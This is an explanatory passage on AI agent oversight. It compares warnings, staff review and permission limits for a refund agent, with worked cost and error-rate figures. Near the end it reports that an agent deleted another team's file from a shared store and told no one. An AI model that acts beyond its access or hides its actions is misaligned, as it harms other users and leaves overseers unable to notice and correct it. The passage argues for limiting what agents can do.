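If a warning led customers to get 30% of the wrong refusals reversed, they would still lose $28 per claim, plus perhaps $3 of their time to check the letter. That $31 is more than the $10 the shop saves, so staff should decide these claims. If appeals were easy enough that 95% of wrong refusals were reversed, customers would lose only $5 in total, and a warning would be good enough. The shop would still be saving money at its customers' expense, so it should share some of the saving with them.

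The severity of mistakes also matters. If the agent wrongly refuses 2% of simple returns on $160 goods, customers lose an average of $3.20 per claim, and the shop can reasonably let the agent decide. A warning would do more harm than good here, because $3 of checking would save each customer less than a dollar on average. For $1,600 laptops, the same error rate would cost customers an average of $32 per claim, and staff should decide unless nearly every mistake could be corrected. If the harm can't be undone, as with a death or the loss of the only copy of a file, a warning is useful only if it reaches people in time to prevent it.

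These comparisons also require knowing the error rate. The shop can measure it for ordinary refunds by running the agent on last year's claims. Where testing is impossible or too slow, a warning can't be much more specific than "the agent might fail", and it makes sense to start with tight limits and relax them as evidence comes in. Some risks are too rare to measure even in a long pilot. To be reasonably sure that an agent causes a certain kind of disaster less than once in 10,000 tasks, somebody would have to watch it complete about 30,000 tasks without causing that disaster.

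It is often easier to take away an agent's ability to cause a disaster than to warn people about the agent. The agent that deleted another team's file from a shared store told no one, so a warning in its user's chat window would not have reached that team. Without knowing the agent's error rate, an administrator could have prevented the deletion by letting it delete only its own team's files.
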